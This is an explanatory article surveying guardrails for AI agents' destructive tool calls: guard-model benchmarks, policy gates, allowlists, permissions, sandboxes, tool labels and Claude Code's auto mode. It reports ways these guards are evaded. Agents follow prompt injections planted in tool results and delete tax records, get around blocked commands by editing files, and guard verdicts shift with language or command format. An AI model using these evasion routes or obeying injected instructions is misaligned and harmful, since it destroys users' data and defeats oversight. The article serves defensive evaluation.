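A keyword filter that lists "borrar" would block this call even though the user asked for it. The guard has enough information to allow this call and to block a similar one that included a thirteenth account.

Some guards receive less than this. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose before its auto mode classifier judges a call, and some products send the guard only the call and a few facts about the computer.

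### Reading structured data

Much of a guard's input consists of nested fields and tool definitions, which look quite different from a conversation. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well guards handle such input. They took records of agents completing tasks correctly and inserted faults, such as a password-like key sent to a weather tool. They used about 90 records for each of 12 kinds of fault and tested 13 general-purpose models and seven specialised guards.

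The guards did poorly at classifying records as "safe" or "unsafe", even when given a list of the risks. The best balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty records flagged and the share of harmless records passed, was 63%, compared with 50% for a guard that flags everything. General-purpose models tended to flag too many records, while several specialised guards flagged too few. One guard built on Llama 3 passed 96% of the harmless records but flagged only 23% of the faulty ones.

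Changing the question made some models much more accurate. Qwen3-14B, an open model, flagged about 90% of harmless records when the only choices were "safe" and "unsafe". With five choices (harmless or one of four broad kinds of risk), it correctly classified 84% of the harmless records and 83% of the faulty ones.

Chen and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' results on other tests. The scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with a test of handling structured data, but only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A guard's good record on harmful chat messages may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will classify tool calls. The 0.8 correlation doesn't prove that trouble with structured data causes the errors, since models differ in many other ways.

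Two of the faults involve tool names. In one, the agent calls a nonexistent tool whose name is a plausible synonym for a real tool's name. Qwen3-14B identified this fault every time, even when it had to pick from all 12 faults. In the other, a tool's description contradicts its name, as when `delete_user` is described as "adds a new user". Qwen3-14B identified only 5% of these mismatches. It may have flagged others under the wrong label, because it put 61% of these mismatches in the correct group when choosing among only five broad groups.

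A guard can find a name that isn't on the tool list just by comparing strings, but noticing a contradictory description requires some understanding of both texts. TraceSafe counts the synonym as a fault because the tool doesn't exist. It doesn't show whether a guard would treat `purge_user` and `delete_user` alike if both were real tools, and Chen and colleagues didn't vary the language.

### Translating only the user's request

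*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tests whether a guard's verdict on the same action changes with the language of the user's request. Its benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, uses 1,220 steps from agents doing banking, travel, office and workplace chat tasks. Earlier researchers had labelled 868 of these steps safe and 352 unsafe. The steps come from only 58 user requests. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated these requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left every tool call, result and label unchanged.

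A guard can also change its verdict by chance or because of a trivial difference in the text. To measure this, Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a placebo version that changed only the spacing. They also reworded each request in English in six ways, including typos, a more polite style and a human paraphrase. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed under the placebo from the share that changed under each translation. For example, TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts in Turkish and 4.5% under the placebo, so the adjusted figure is 4.8 percentage points.

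The 19 guards tested ranged from leading commercial models to small open ones. The table gives results for six, with changes in percentage points.

| Guard | Recall in English | Change in Turkish | Change in Amharic | False-positive rate in English | Change in Turkish | Change in Amharic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | −4.3 | −7.4 | 17.2% | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 89.2% | −3.1 | +0.3 | 7.1% | +2.8 | +1.8 |
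| Gemma 4 12B | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.3% | +2.0 | +2.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | +0.3 | +1.7 | 33.8% | +4.1 | +5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | −0.4 | Not tested | 7.2% | +0.5 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Translation caused a statistically significant loss of recall only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps instead. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had no significant change in either error rate in any language they were tested in. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average adjusted change in verdicts rose from 1.5 points in French to 4.4 in Amharic.

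Size may not be the reason for the two kinds of error. In English, the Gemma and Qwen guards with 12 to 27 billion parameters caught every unsafe step but blocked 30% to 35% of the harmless ones. Guards that block so often are unlikely to start missing attacks because of a small change in the input. Nemotron Nano 9B already missed nearly half of the attacks in English. The test included so few model families that it's hard to separate the effect of a guard's size from the effect of its overall tendency to block.

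The four guards built to judge agents' actions changed their verdicts the most. Their adjusted changes averaged 2.9 to 7.7 points across the translations, compared with 1.3 to 3.5 points for the English rewordings. Some changes were improvements. For example, ShieldAgent blocked 44% of harmless steps in English and 4 to 8 points fewer in the other languages, while its recall stayed about the same. English rewording had little effect on the general-purpose guards, whose verdicts changed by at most 1.4 points more than with the placebo.

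### A few requests cause most of the changes

Language had a much larger effect on some requests than these averages show. When a user asked for the highest-rated hotel in Paris, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's 26 steps if the request was in English and 92% if it was in Turkish. A Turkish speaker with this request would have found the agent almost unusable, although the guard's overall false-positive rate was less than three percentage points higher in Turkish than in English. On a request about a Facebook security code, the block rate instead fell from 92% in English to 33% in Swahili.

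Several guards performed poorly on long requests with numbered tasks. A company could therefore learn more by testing translations of its longest real requests than by testing many short ones.

This concentration also makes the results less certain. Demirkiran and Ernstberger calculated their margins of error as if the 589 agent runs were independent, but all the runs came from the same 58 translated requests. They acknowledge that the margins are probably too narrow, so a change of one or two points in a single language is weak evidence. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so they checked those versions with two models and by translating them back into English.

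The agent's history stayed in English, which may have caused some of the changes. In about 60% of the steps, the history or the agent's latest thought repeated most of the important words in the English request. TS-Guard and Nemotron Nano 9B changed more verdicts on these steps, perhaps because the translated request seemed not to match the English text. Nemotron 3.5 and Gemma 4 26B changed more verdicts when nothing in the history repeated the request, which suggests that they treated the foreign-language request itself as suspicious. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found this pattern after seeing the results, and it only partly matched their expectations.

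In a real Turkish session, the agent's thoughts and the documents it reads might be in Turkish too. That would remove the mismatch but give the guard more Turkish to read, so the error rate for Turkish users could be higher or lower than in this test. The tool names, descriptions and arguments also stayed in English, so LinguaGuardBench doesn't test whether any guard would recognise a call to `borrar_registro` as a deletion.

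### Why the strongest guard didn't need the request

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy in LinguaGuardBench, 98%, and its verdicts were the same in all five languages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger then removed the user's request from the model's input. Over three runs of the 1,220 English steps, none of the 3,660 verdicts changed.

This was possible because the history contained enough evidence. The attacks in these steps are prompt injections, so the planted instruction often appears in a tool's result before the agent acts on it. The agent's thoughts also often restate what the user wanted. A strong model can spot the attack from this material, and the language of the user's request doesn't matter if the model doesn't need the request.

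Gemini's perfect consistency is therefore weak evidence that it can judge a Turkish or Amharic request correctly. A second experiment suggests it does use the request when it matters. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, ran the same model on steps from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which the users themselves often ask for something harmful. Gemini caught 83% of the unsafe steps with the request and 76% without it. They didn't translate those requests, so Gemini's performance on them in other languages is unknown.

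Whether a guard should allow a deletion often depends on the user's request. If the history contains only a list of accounts, a guard that ignores the request can't determine whether the user asked the agent to delete them or count them.

### Writing the same action in another form

ToolRosetta's main purpose is to test whether a guard's verdict depends on how an agent writes an action. Many coding agents do most of their work through one general tool that runs shell commands or programs. The guard then receives the real action as a string inside an argument, like a query passed to `execute_sql`.

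Demirkiran and Ernstberger used the 1,220 steps from LinguaGuardBench and another 718 from AgentHarm. Software rewrote each action as a Python call and as a shell command, then converted both back to check that the tool and arguments hadn't changed. A third version described the action in an English sentence without naming the tool. A fourth kept the original call but removed the agent's explanation for it. They adjusted the changes in verdicts for placebo effects as before.

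The next table shows how often seven of the guards wrongly blocked harmless steps from the first set.

| Guard | Original form | Change as Python | Change as shell command |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 |
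| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

TS-Guard blocked 196 harmless actions that it had allowed before they were rewritten as shell commands. Its recall rose by 6.6 points, but the extra false alarms lowered its balanced accuracy from 90% to 83%. On 4,826 steps from another benchmark, the shell form raised its false-positive rate by 38 points.

None of the guards in the main results had a statistically significant loss of recall in the Python or shell form. A keyword filter, by contrast, usually fails by missing harmful actions. For the company, a specialised guard like TS-Guard might stop `rm_rf` and `delete_records` equally well but interrupt a lot of harmless work when the agent switches to shell commands.

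These results fit the correlation that Chen and colleagues found between judging tool calls and handling structured data. They are also stronger evidence that format matters, because only the form of the action changed. But StepGuard's results hardly changed, so small, specialised guards aren't always sensitive to format. Its developers trained it on pairs of different actions in the same context, which may have helped, though five specialised guards are too few to identify the reason. Three of the other four normally judge whole runs or plans, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to adapt the input for them.

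The plain-English version comes closest to testing whether guards depend on tool names. Four of the eleven guards accept only structured tool calls and rejected the sentences. For each of the other seven, the share of changed verdicts was at most three percentage points higher than under the placebo. This suggests that these seven didn't need the tool's name in the action if an English sentence explained what the action did. However, the tool definitions still contained the original names, and the result doesn't show that the guards could interpret an opaque name such as `job_17`.

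Removing the agent's explanation changed how often guards wrongly blocked harmless steps. The rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, because the explanations in these steps repeated planted instructions, but rose by 11.9 points for AgentDoG. A company that wants to remove the explanations, as Anthropic does, should first check how this affects its own guard's false alarms.

For these rewrites, a short program that converts the command back into a normal tool call eliminates the problem. This doesn't work for every program an agent might write, since a long script can contain loops, conditions and several actions. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tested only one style of Python and one style of shell command, and kept the same tool names in both.

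### Giving the guard rules and examples

A company may want its guard to enforce particular rules, such as "ask before permanently deleting data". *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested how best to write such rules for Agent Approve, which makes a policy engine for coding agents. Its dataset has 2,643 artificial tool calls, labeled for 28 rules. In the main test, the models saw only the call and basic facts such as the working folder, and judged each call against 23 rules that would normally block an action or ask the user about it.

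Most of the 24 models were decision models, which became available in September 2026. A decision model takes a description of a situation and a list of questions, and returns a probability for each question without writing any text. Here each question was whether the call matched one of the rules, and a probability of at least 50% counted as a match. Ordinary code then used the matches to decide whether to allow the call, block it or ask the user.

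Beno first gave the models a one-sentence definition of each rule, then added examples and counterexamples. For permanent deletion, the examples included emptying a file and removing temporary folders. The counterexamples included moving a file to the trash, previewing a deletion without carrying it out, and writing a note that mentions a delete command. A keyword filter would probably block the note and might miss the emptied file.

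The next table gives the results for Jev 1.14, a decision model from TypeSafe, on 1,108 calls that Beno had set aside for the final test.

| | Definitions only | With examples and counterexamples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall, counted by rule | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| False-positive rate, counted by rule | 2.49% | 0.83% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 30.6% (77 of 252) | 4.8% (12 of 252) |
| Harmful actions that matched none of the correct rules | 3.1% | 1.3% |

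Recall rose for all 23 models still available, by between 5.5 and 26.1 points, and the false-positive rate fell for 21 of them. On 320 calls from new scenarios, Jev's recall rose from 84.6% to 95.6%, and it interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions instead of 15.

Some of this gain comes from how Beno labelled the data. GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels using a rulebook with the same detailed boundaries as the examples. A model that reads only "permanently deletes data" might reasonably decide that clearing a temporary folder doesn't count. The labellers counted it, so the examples partly showed the models the labellers' boundaries. That part of the gain is still useful to a company, which also has its own idea of what a rule should cover, but it doesn't mean the models became better at recognising danger in general.

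### Removing the names from the examples

Beno tested whether models treat the examples as a list of commands to match, much as a keyword filter would. The test replaced the names of commands, options, tools and services in the examples with descriptions of what they do. The recall of the ten strongest models changed by at most half a point. Six weaker models lost 2 to 10 points, so they seem to depend more on concrete names.

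False alarms could rise even when recall was stable. Without the names, Perplexity Decider Flash v1.2 lost only half a point of recall, but the share of harmless actions it interrupted rose from 10.7% to 20.6%. For Jev 1.14, both figures barely changed.

The strong models evidently identified what the commands did without the rules naming them. But Beno removed the names only from the rules, so each call the guard judged still contained familiar names, and words such as "push" and "reset" stayed in the rules too. A model's training data probably includes many public explanations of common shell and database commands, while nobody outside the company may ever have written about its `weed_catalogue` tool. The test doesn't show what happens with such a tool, or with SAP's LVORM field, and it didn't compare languages.

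A guard can also fail because it doesn't receive the whole action. In a small test with 20 long actions, cutting each off at about 16,000 characters reduced recall by 9 to 39 percentage points for 19 of 21 models. Ten models fell from 100% to the same 65.2%, which suggests that the evidence was in the missing part and a better model would not have helped.

### How false alarms add up over 23 rules

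A small error rate for each rule can produce many interruptions because any one of the 23 rules can stop a harmless action. If each rule has a false-positive rate *f* and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *f*)²³.

The formula overestimates the share of harmless actions that Jev interrupts, both with and without examples. With definitions only, Jev's false-positive rate was 2.49%, so the formula predicts 44%, but Jev interrupted 30.6%. With examples, the false-positive rate was 0.83%, so the formula predicts 17%, but Jev interrupted 4.8%.

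One reason is that the errors aren't independent. Suppose an agent previews a deletion on a live database. A guard that mistakes the preview for a real deletion may match the rules on permanent deletion, database changes and production systems all at once. It has then made three errors but interrupted only one action, whereas the same errors on three separate actions would have caused three interruptions.

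The two percentages also cover different sets of actions. Beno calculated the false-positive rate from every rule that didn't apply to an action, even when the action was harmful. If an agent deletes a production database and the guard also wrongly reports that the agent sent data outside the company, the extra report counts as a false positive, but it doesn't cause an unnecessary interruption because the guard should stop the deletion anyway.

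By Beno's totals, the test had about 23,500 judgements for which the correct answer was "no match". Only 5,796 of these (252 × 23), or about a quarter, came from completely harmless actions. With examples, Jev's false-positive rate of 0.83% amounts to about 195 false positives across the test, but Jev interrupted only 12 harmless actions. Most of the false positives must therefore have been on other actions or clustered on those 12.

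Differences in the rules' error rates can't explain the gap. If the errors were independent and the average rate stayed the same, unequal rates would make the predicted total slightly higher.

The formula can also underestimate interruptions. With examples, Liquid d1-ultra had a false-positive rate of 0.23% per rule, which predicts interruptions on about 5% of harmless actions, but the actual share was 6.0%. An operator should therefore count interrupted actions directly. For Jev, the examples cut the false-positive rate to a third of its earlier level and interruptions to less than a sixth, so the per-rule rate alone would have understated the benefit.

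At Jev's measured rates, an agent that made 200 harmless calls in a day would cause about 61 interruptions with definitions only and 10 with examples. Real figures could differ a lot because the dataset deliberately includes harmless calls that look dangerous, the operator may use other rules, and the sample has only 252 actions. Beno's 95% interval for the fall in interruptions runs from 13 to 41 points.

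### Rewording a policy without changing it

The wording of a safety policy can affect a model's verdict on an agent's actions even if the policy's meaning stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave language models a record of an agent's work and a written safety policy, and asked whether the agent had acted safely. They then rewrote the policy by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions to a separate section at the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's meaning.

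Models can give different answers even when they receive the same prompt twice, so Weng and colleagues subtracted the share of verdicts that changed in reruns from the share that changed with each rewrite. The first three columns of numbers below show the results in percentage points. A negative figure means that fewer verdicts changed with the rewrite than in the reruns.

| Model | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Position of exceptions | Changed in identical reruns |
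|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 6.3% |

Weng and colleagues give 9.1% as the largest effect, but their detailed results include an effect of 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Synonyms had the smallest effect on four of the five models, so matching particular words doesn't seem to be the main problem. Moving an exception was more disruptive for most of the smaller models. In one case, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, and a model judged the agent unsafe under the original policy but safe after the exceptions were moved, although the exceptions had nothing to do with the case.

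The models responded sensibly to a real change in the policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The smaller models were therefore following the policy, but its arrangement also affected their verdicts.

GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model in the test, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than in identical reruns. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases with an equivalent policy. But randomness could explain those changes, since rewording didn't increase the overall number. The more practical problem for a company might be that 6.3% of verdicts changed in identical reruns, so the same action can pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

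The study covers English policies and verdicts on whole records, so the figures may not apply directly to a guard that checks each call. A company whose policy says "never delete customer records, except test accounts" could still run a similar check by moving the exception and comparing the verdicts. If it translates the policy, it should test the translation separately, because in Mozilla's Farsi test, some guards' verdicts changed with the policy's language.

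### Testing a guard on unfamiliar tool names

None of these experiments changed the language of a tool's name while keeping the action the same. A company could test this with its own records by replacing `delete_record` with `borrar_registro` in the tool list, the history and the proposed call, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing the guard's verdicts. It should also run the original version twice to see how many verdicts change by chance.

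Suppose the company has 200 harmful calls. The guard changes its verdict on 6 of them when it judges the original version again, and on 20 after the name changes. The new name then accounts for about 14 changes, or 7% of the calls. The company also needs to know whether the guard now misses these calls or now catches them, because missing 14 more deletions is much worse than catching 14 more. Repeating the comparison with harmless calls would show any increase in false alarms.

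The tool's description needs a separate test. A guard may handle `borrar_registro` well only because the tool is described in English as deleting a record. The company can test the Spanish name with an English description, a Spanish description and no description. If recall falls only when there is no description, requiring a clear description for every tool may be enough. This would not help if the description is wrong, as with the `delete_user` tool in TraceSafe, which is described as adding a user.

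Small companies may not have enough harmful calls to measure a guard's miss rate precisely. If a guard catches all 20 deletions in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence limit and assuming the 20 are a random sample. Artificial cases can enlarge the test, but a hundred variations on the same request are weaker evidence than a hundred different requests, as the results for the Paris hotel show.

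## Guardrails that do not rely on names

Even a fairly elaborate keyword search can miss most of the destructive tools in real code. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that looked for verbs such as "delete", "send" and "transfer" in tool names, and for warnings in descriptions and labels. They then went through 40 projects in full to see what the program had missed. It had found 188 of the destructive tools in the code but flagged only 54 (29%).

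Better word lists would raise that figure, but a company can also limit what an agent is able to do, whatever its tools are called.

### Allowlists

An allowlist needs an inventory of reviewed tools. Calls to unreviewed tools such as `borrar_registro` and `weed_catalogue` wait for a person, even if nobody on the security team knows Spanish or library jargon. Once a reviewer has approved `list_deleted_files` and `show_dropdown`, the allowlist lets calls to them through.

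The main drawback of an allowlist is the wait to approve each new tool, which tempts people to write entries so broad that the list barely restricts the agent. According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had allowed every shell command by June 2026, and another 43% had allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything.

An allowlist still identifies tools by name, and a supplier can change what a tool does without renaming it. Each entry should therefore specify the server and the reviewed version of the tool, and any change should trigger a new review. Approving `execute_sql` allows any query, so a company might replace it with narrower tools, such as one that can only count customers.

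### Permissions on the data itself

A company can give the agent its own database account without permission to delete customer records. The database then rejects the deletion whether the agent calls `delete_records`, `borrar_registro` or `execute_sql`. This works only if the tool uses the restricted account. Many tool servers log in with their own credentials, which may have far broader permissions than the agent needs.

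Permissions also have to be specific enough for the task. An agent that corrects product weights in SAP needs to update the materials table, so a rule against deleting rows won't stop it from marking a product for deletion by putting an X in the LVORM field. The company would need a separate permission for that field.

Legitimate deletions are the main difficulty. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a similar problem at a research group whose compiler had to read confidential files that its coding agent was not allowed to see. An administrator can solve part of this problem with type enforcement, which assigns programs and files to categories, lists what each category of program may do to each category of file, and refuses everything else. Ordinary users usually can't install such a policy, but they can set up a trusted broker, a separate program that holds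 the access rights and accepts only narrow requests from the agent.

For the example company, the broker could be a small deletion service that accepts a customer number and deletes the record only if it belongs to a test account. The agent must not be able to edit the field that marks test accounts, or it could make any customer deletable. Someone also has to maintain the service and decide how much it reports back. In Roy's case, a broker that returned only "pass" or "fail" would have kept the agent from fixing its errors, while one that returned the compiler's messages would have leaked lines from the confidential files.

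### Sandboxes and trial runs

A sandbox sets limits through the operating system. Claude Code's sandbox isolates shell commands from the network and other files, and the agent can write only to its starting folder and subfolders, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). A command to wipe a disk would therefore fail. The agent can still destroy the project in its own folder, and a call to a remote database tool doesn't pass through the sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

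Roy found that, of 15 routes to a protected file in one setup, permission rules and the sandbox both covered 2, the sandbox alone covered 7, permission rules alone covered 1, and neither covered 5.

A sandbox can also show what a command does before the result becomes permanent. The command `make clean` may delete temporary build files in one project and the source code in another, depending on each project's instructions. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network off, and records file changes, attempted connections and output. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper then either keeps the result or restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

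The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
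| The same, plus effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the model predicted a command's effects, it prevented slightly more harm than when it observed them, but it also blocked most of the harmless twins. Observing the effects let it distinguish harmful commands from their harmless twins. The sandbox added only about half a second to each allowed command, and the approval decision took a median of 3.2 seconds.

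A trial run can't undo an email or a change to someone else's server, so Caper has to cut off outside connections. Code can also behave differently the second time it runs, or hide its effects when it detects a sandbox, and Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who tried this. For a database, a company can get a similar preview from a transaction, which makes changes provisionally and can cancel them. If a request to remove 12 test accounts would delete 4,000 rows, software can cancel the transaction without interpreting the tool's name.

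### Labels that declare a tool's effects

The Model Context Protocol lets a server label each tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or connected to outside systems. These labels work in any language, so if a programmer marks `borrar_registro` as destructive, an application can ask for confirmation without translating the name. However, a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that applications must not trust labels from untrusted servers, and that a tool without labels counts as potentially destructive by default.

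Label use varies between collections of tools. Shi and colleagues found labels on only 325 of 1,856 tools (18%) in popular projects. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), which covered 98,291 tools in the official registry, found that servers commonly sent labels. The first study examined source code and the second queried running servers, which may explain some of the difference.

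Even an accurate label describes the whole tool rather than a particular call. `execute_sql` has the same label whether it counts customers or deletes them, as does `update_material` whether it changes a weight or sets LVORM. Labels also don't show whether an action can be undone, or whether several harmless calls add up to a harmful result. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that overspends by booking a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. It can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

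### When nobody asks the user

The host program, the application that runs the agent, can ask a person to approve a destructive call before sending it. The server can also ask, but only if the host can pass the question on. Yao and colleagues measured both kinds of approval in November 2026. They sampled 1,000 projects from the official registry and graded tools that could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

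| Confirmation on the server's side | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---:|
| None, and no "destructive" label | 70% |
| A "destructive" label only | 20% |
| A confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if possible, otherwise runs anyway | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools (95% interval 82% to 95%) had no confirmation of their own. The estimate probably includes some actions people would consider reversible, such as renaming a project.

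Confirmations that the model can supply are weak protection. In one test, a user asked the agent to delete an old draft, and a list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete tax records too. One version of the server required the agent to set `confirm=true`. Even when the planted text didn't mention this setting, models supplied it and deleted the tax records in 127 of 169 attempts.

Of 41 open-source hosts, 32 also had no approval step by default, including all 16 kits for building agents and 16 of the 25 finished applications. Yao and colleagues then paired each sampled destructive tool with each application. In 60.7% of the pairs, nothing required a person's approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5%. These percentages count pairs of tools and applications, so they don't show how many real deletions happen without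 approval.

The "destructive" label made no difference in 39 of the 41 hosts. If every host asked for approval for every tool except those labelled read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools wrongly labelled as safe. Counting destructive tools that the search program missed would raise the 5.4% to at least 10.6% across all hosts. It is therefore reasonable for a host to ask for approval when a tool's label is missing or says "destructive", but a "safe" label from an unknown supplier is a poor reason not to ask.

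The stricter default would also prompt users much more often. For tools that the search program flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

### Approval fatigue and auto mode

People who see many harmless prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. Users were approving 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts when Anthropic first described auto mode, and 97% by August 2026. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem to pay more attention to whole plans than to individual commands.

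Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

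Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a classifier. Tools that can't change anything skip the classifier, and so do edits to files inside the project, because developers can review those edits through version control. Shell commands, outside tools and most other actions go to the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

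Anthropic reported that the classifier had a 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, in addition to the 0.4% false-positive rate and 17% miss rate given earlier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might count "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite a repository's history.

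In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found much higher error rates on harder cases. They wrote 128 requests that left the target or the acceptable risk unclear, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. The classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. More than a third of all actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file, much as an agent can get around a denylist with a different command.

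The classifier also doesn't see what a script will do unless the agent's calls include the script's text. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on their tasks with hidden deletions, using an OpenAI model as the classifier, and 62.7% ended in harm. When they replaced the classifier with Caper in Claude Code, the rate fell to 6.9%.

Anthropic has since given auto mode's classifier information about whether a code repository is public or private, and the classifier now checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it. After these and other changes, its miss rate on attacks written by Apollo Research, a safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Organisations can also add "hard deny" rules that a user's request can't override. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most other Claude apps.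 None of Anthropic's later results repeat the test by Ji and colleagues, so it's unclear how much these changes help with ambiguous requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves and, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that they run auto mode in an isolated environment.

### Turning a written policy into rules

A company can also use a language model to write the rules in advance and let ordinary software enforce them. Yu, Kim and Choi tested this in *NOMOS* in October 2026. Their system splits a policy into clauses, and a model converts each clause into possible rules by choosing from a fixed set of conditions. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` when the reservation is in basic economy. The model does this five times, and the system keeps only the rules that appear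 in a majority of the runs.

Software then checks each proposed rule against the list of tools. Many of the rules could not have worked. In an airline test, 29 of 79 proposed rules (37%) had a structural defect, and in a retail test 7 of 53 did (13%). One retail rule required the agent to authenticate customers before using any tool, but also blocked the tools that authenticate customers.

While the agent works, the system takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't get past a rule by claiming that the user said yes. Yu and colleagues measured how often calls that changed data broke the policy.

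| Test | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% |

These figures assume that each change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rates without the rules fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, so the rules still bring a large improvement. Under the rules, the airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353 but completed at least as many tasks.

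The rules reduced task success much more in other kinds of work. On tests without any attack, it fell by 5 percentage points for travel, 8 for banking, 23 for office work and 76 for workplace chat. The main rule let the agent change or contact only things the user had named. This works for a request to pay a known person, but a chat assistant often has to open a link or message a channel that it found by reading.

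The software also relied on a list of verbs to decide whether a user had asked for a change, and it refused a request to "add an event" because "add" wasn't on the list. A Spanish request could fail for the same reason. The rules also cover only the tools they list, so a newly added `borrar_registro` would have no rule until the company converted its policy again. An allowlist can block the new tool until then.

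### The missed actions in a layered design

These guardrails fail in different ways, so the example company could combine several. The next table shows which ones could stop the actions that its filter for "delete", "drop" and "remove" misses.

| Missed action | What could stop it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `borrar_registro` on a live customer | The allowlist until review, then the deletion service | The agent can edit the test-account mark |
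| `execute_sql` with a query that deletes a table | A database account without that right | The account can still overwrite records |
| `update_material` with an X in LVORM | A permission on that field | Nobody knows what the field does |
| `weed_catalogue` | The allowlist, then a limit on how many records it can remove | The reviewer misunderstands "weed" |
| `rm_rf` outside the project folder | The sandbox | The tool runs outside the sandbox |
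| A force-push over shared history | Repository permissions | The agent has an administrator's login |

Suppose a user asks the agent to delete 12 test accounts. The tool `borrar_registro` ("delete record") is on the allowlist, and the deletion service confirms that all 12 are test accounts, so the deletion goes ahead without a prompt. If the agent adds a real customer to the list, the service refuses to delete that record. The classifier and the user judge only the actions that permissions can't settle, such as sending an email. Users who get fewer prompts are also more likely to read them.

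Text normalisation and a short denylist can still run before these checks to catch obvious mistakes with little effort. However, the company shouldn't count each layer as independent protection. If a real account is wrongly marked as a test account, and the deletion service and the classifier both rely on that mark, both will fail.

### A coverage test

The company can find out where the combined system fails by testing it with different actions, names, languages and trades.

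- Actions: deleting a record, marking one for deletion, emptying a table, overwriting a file and sending data outside the company.
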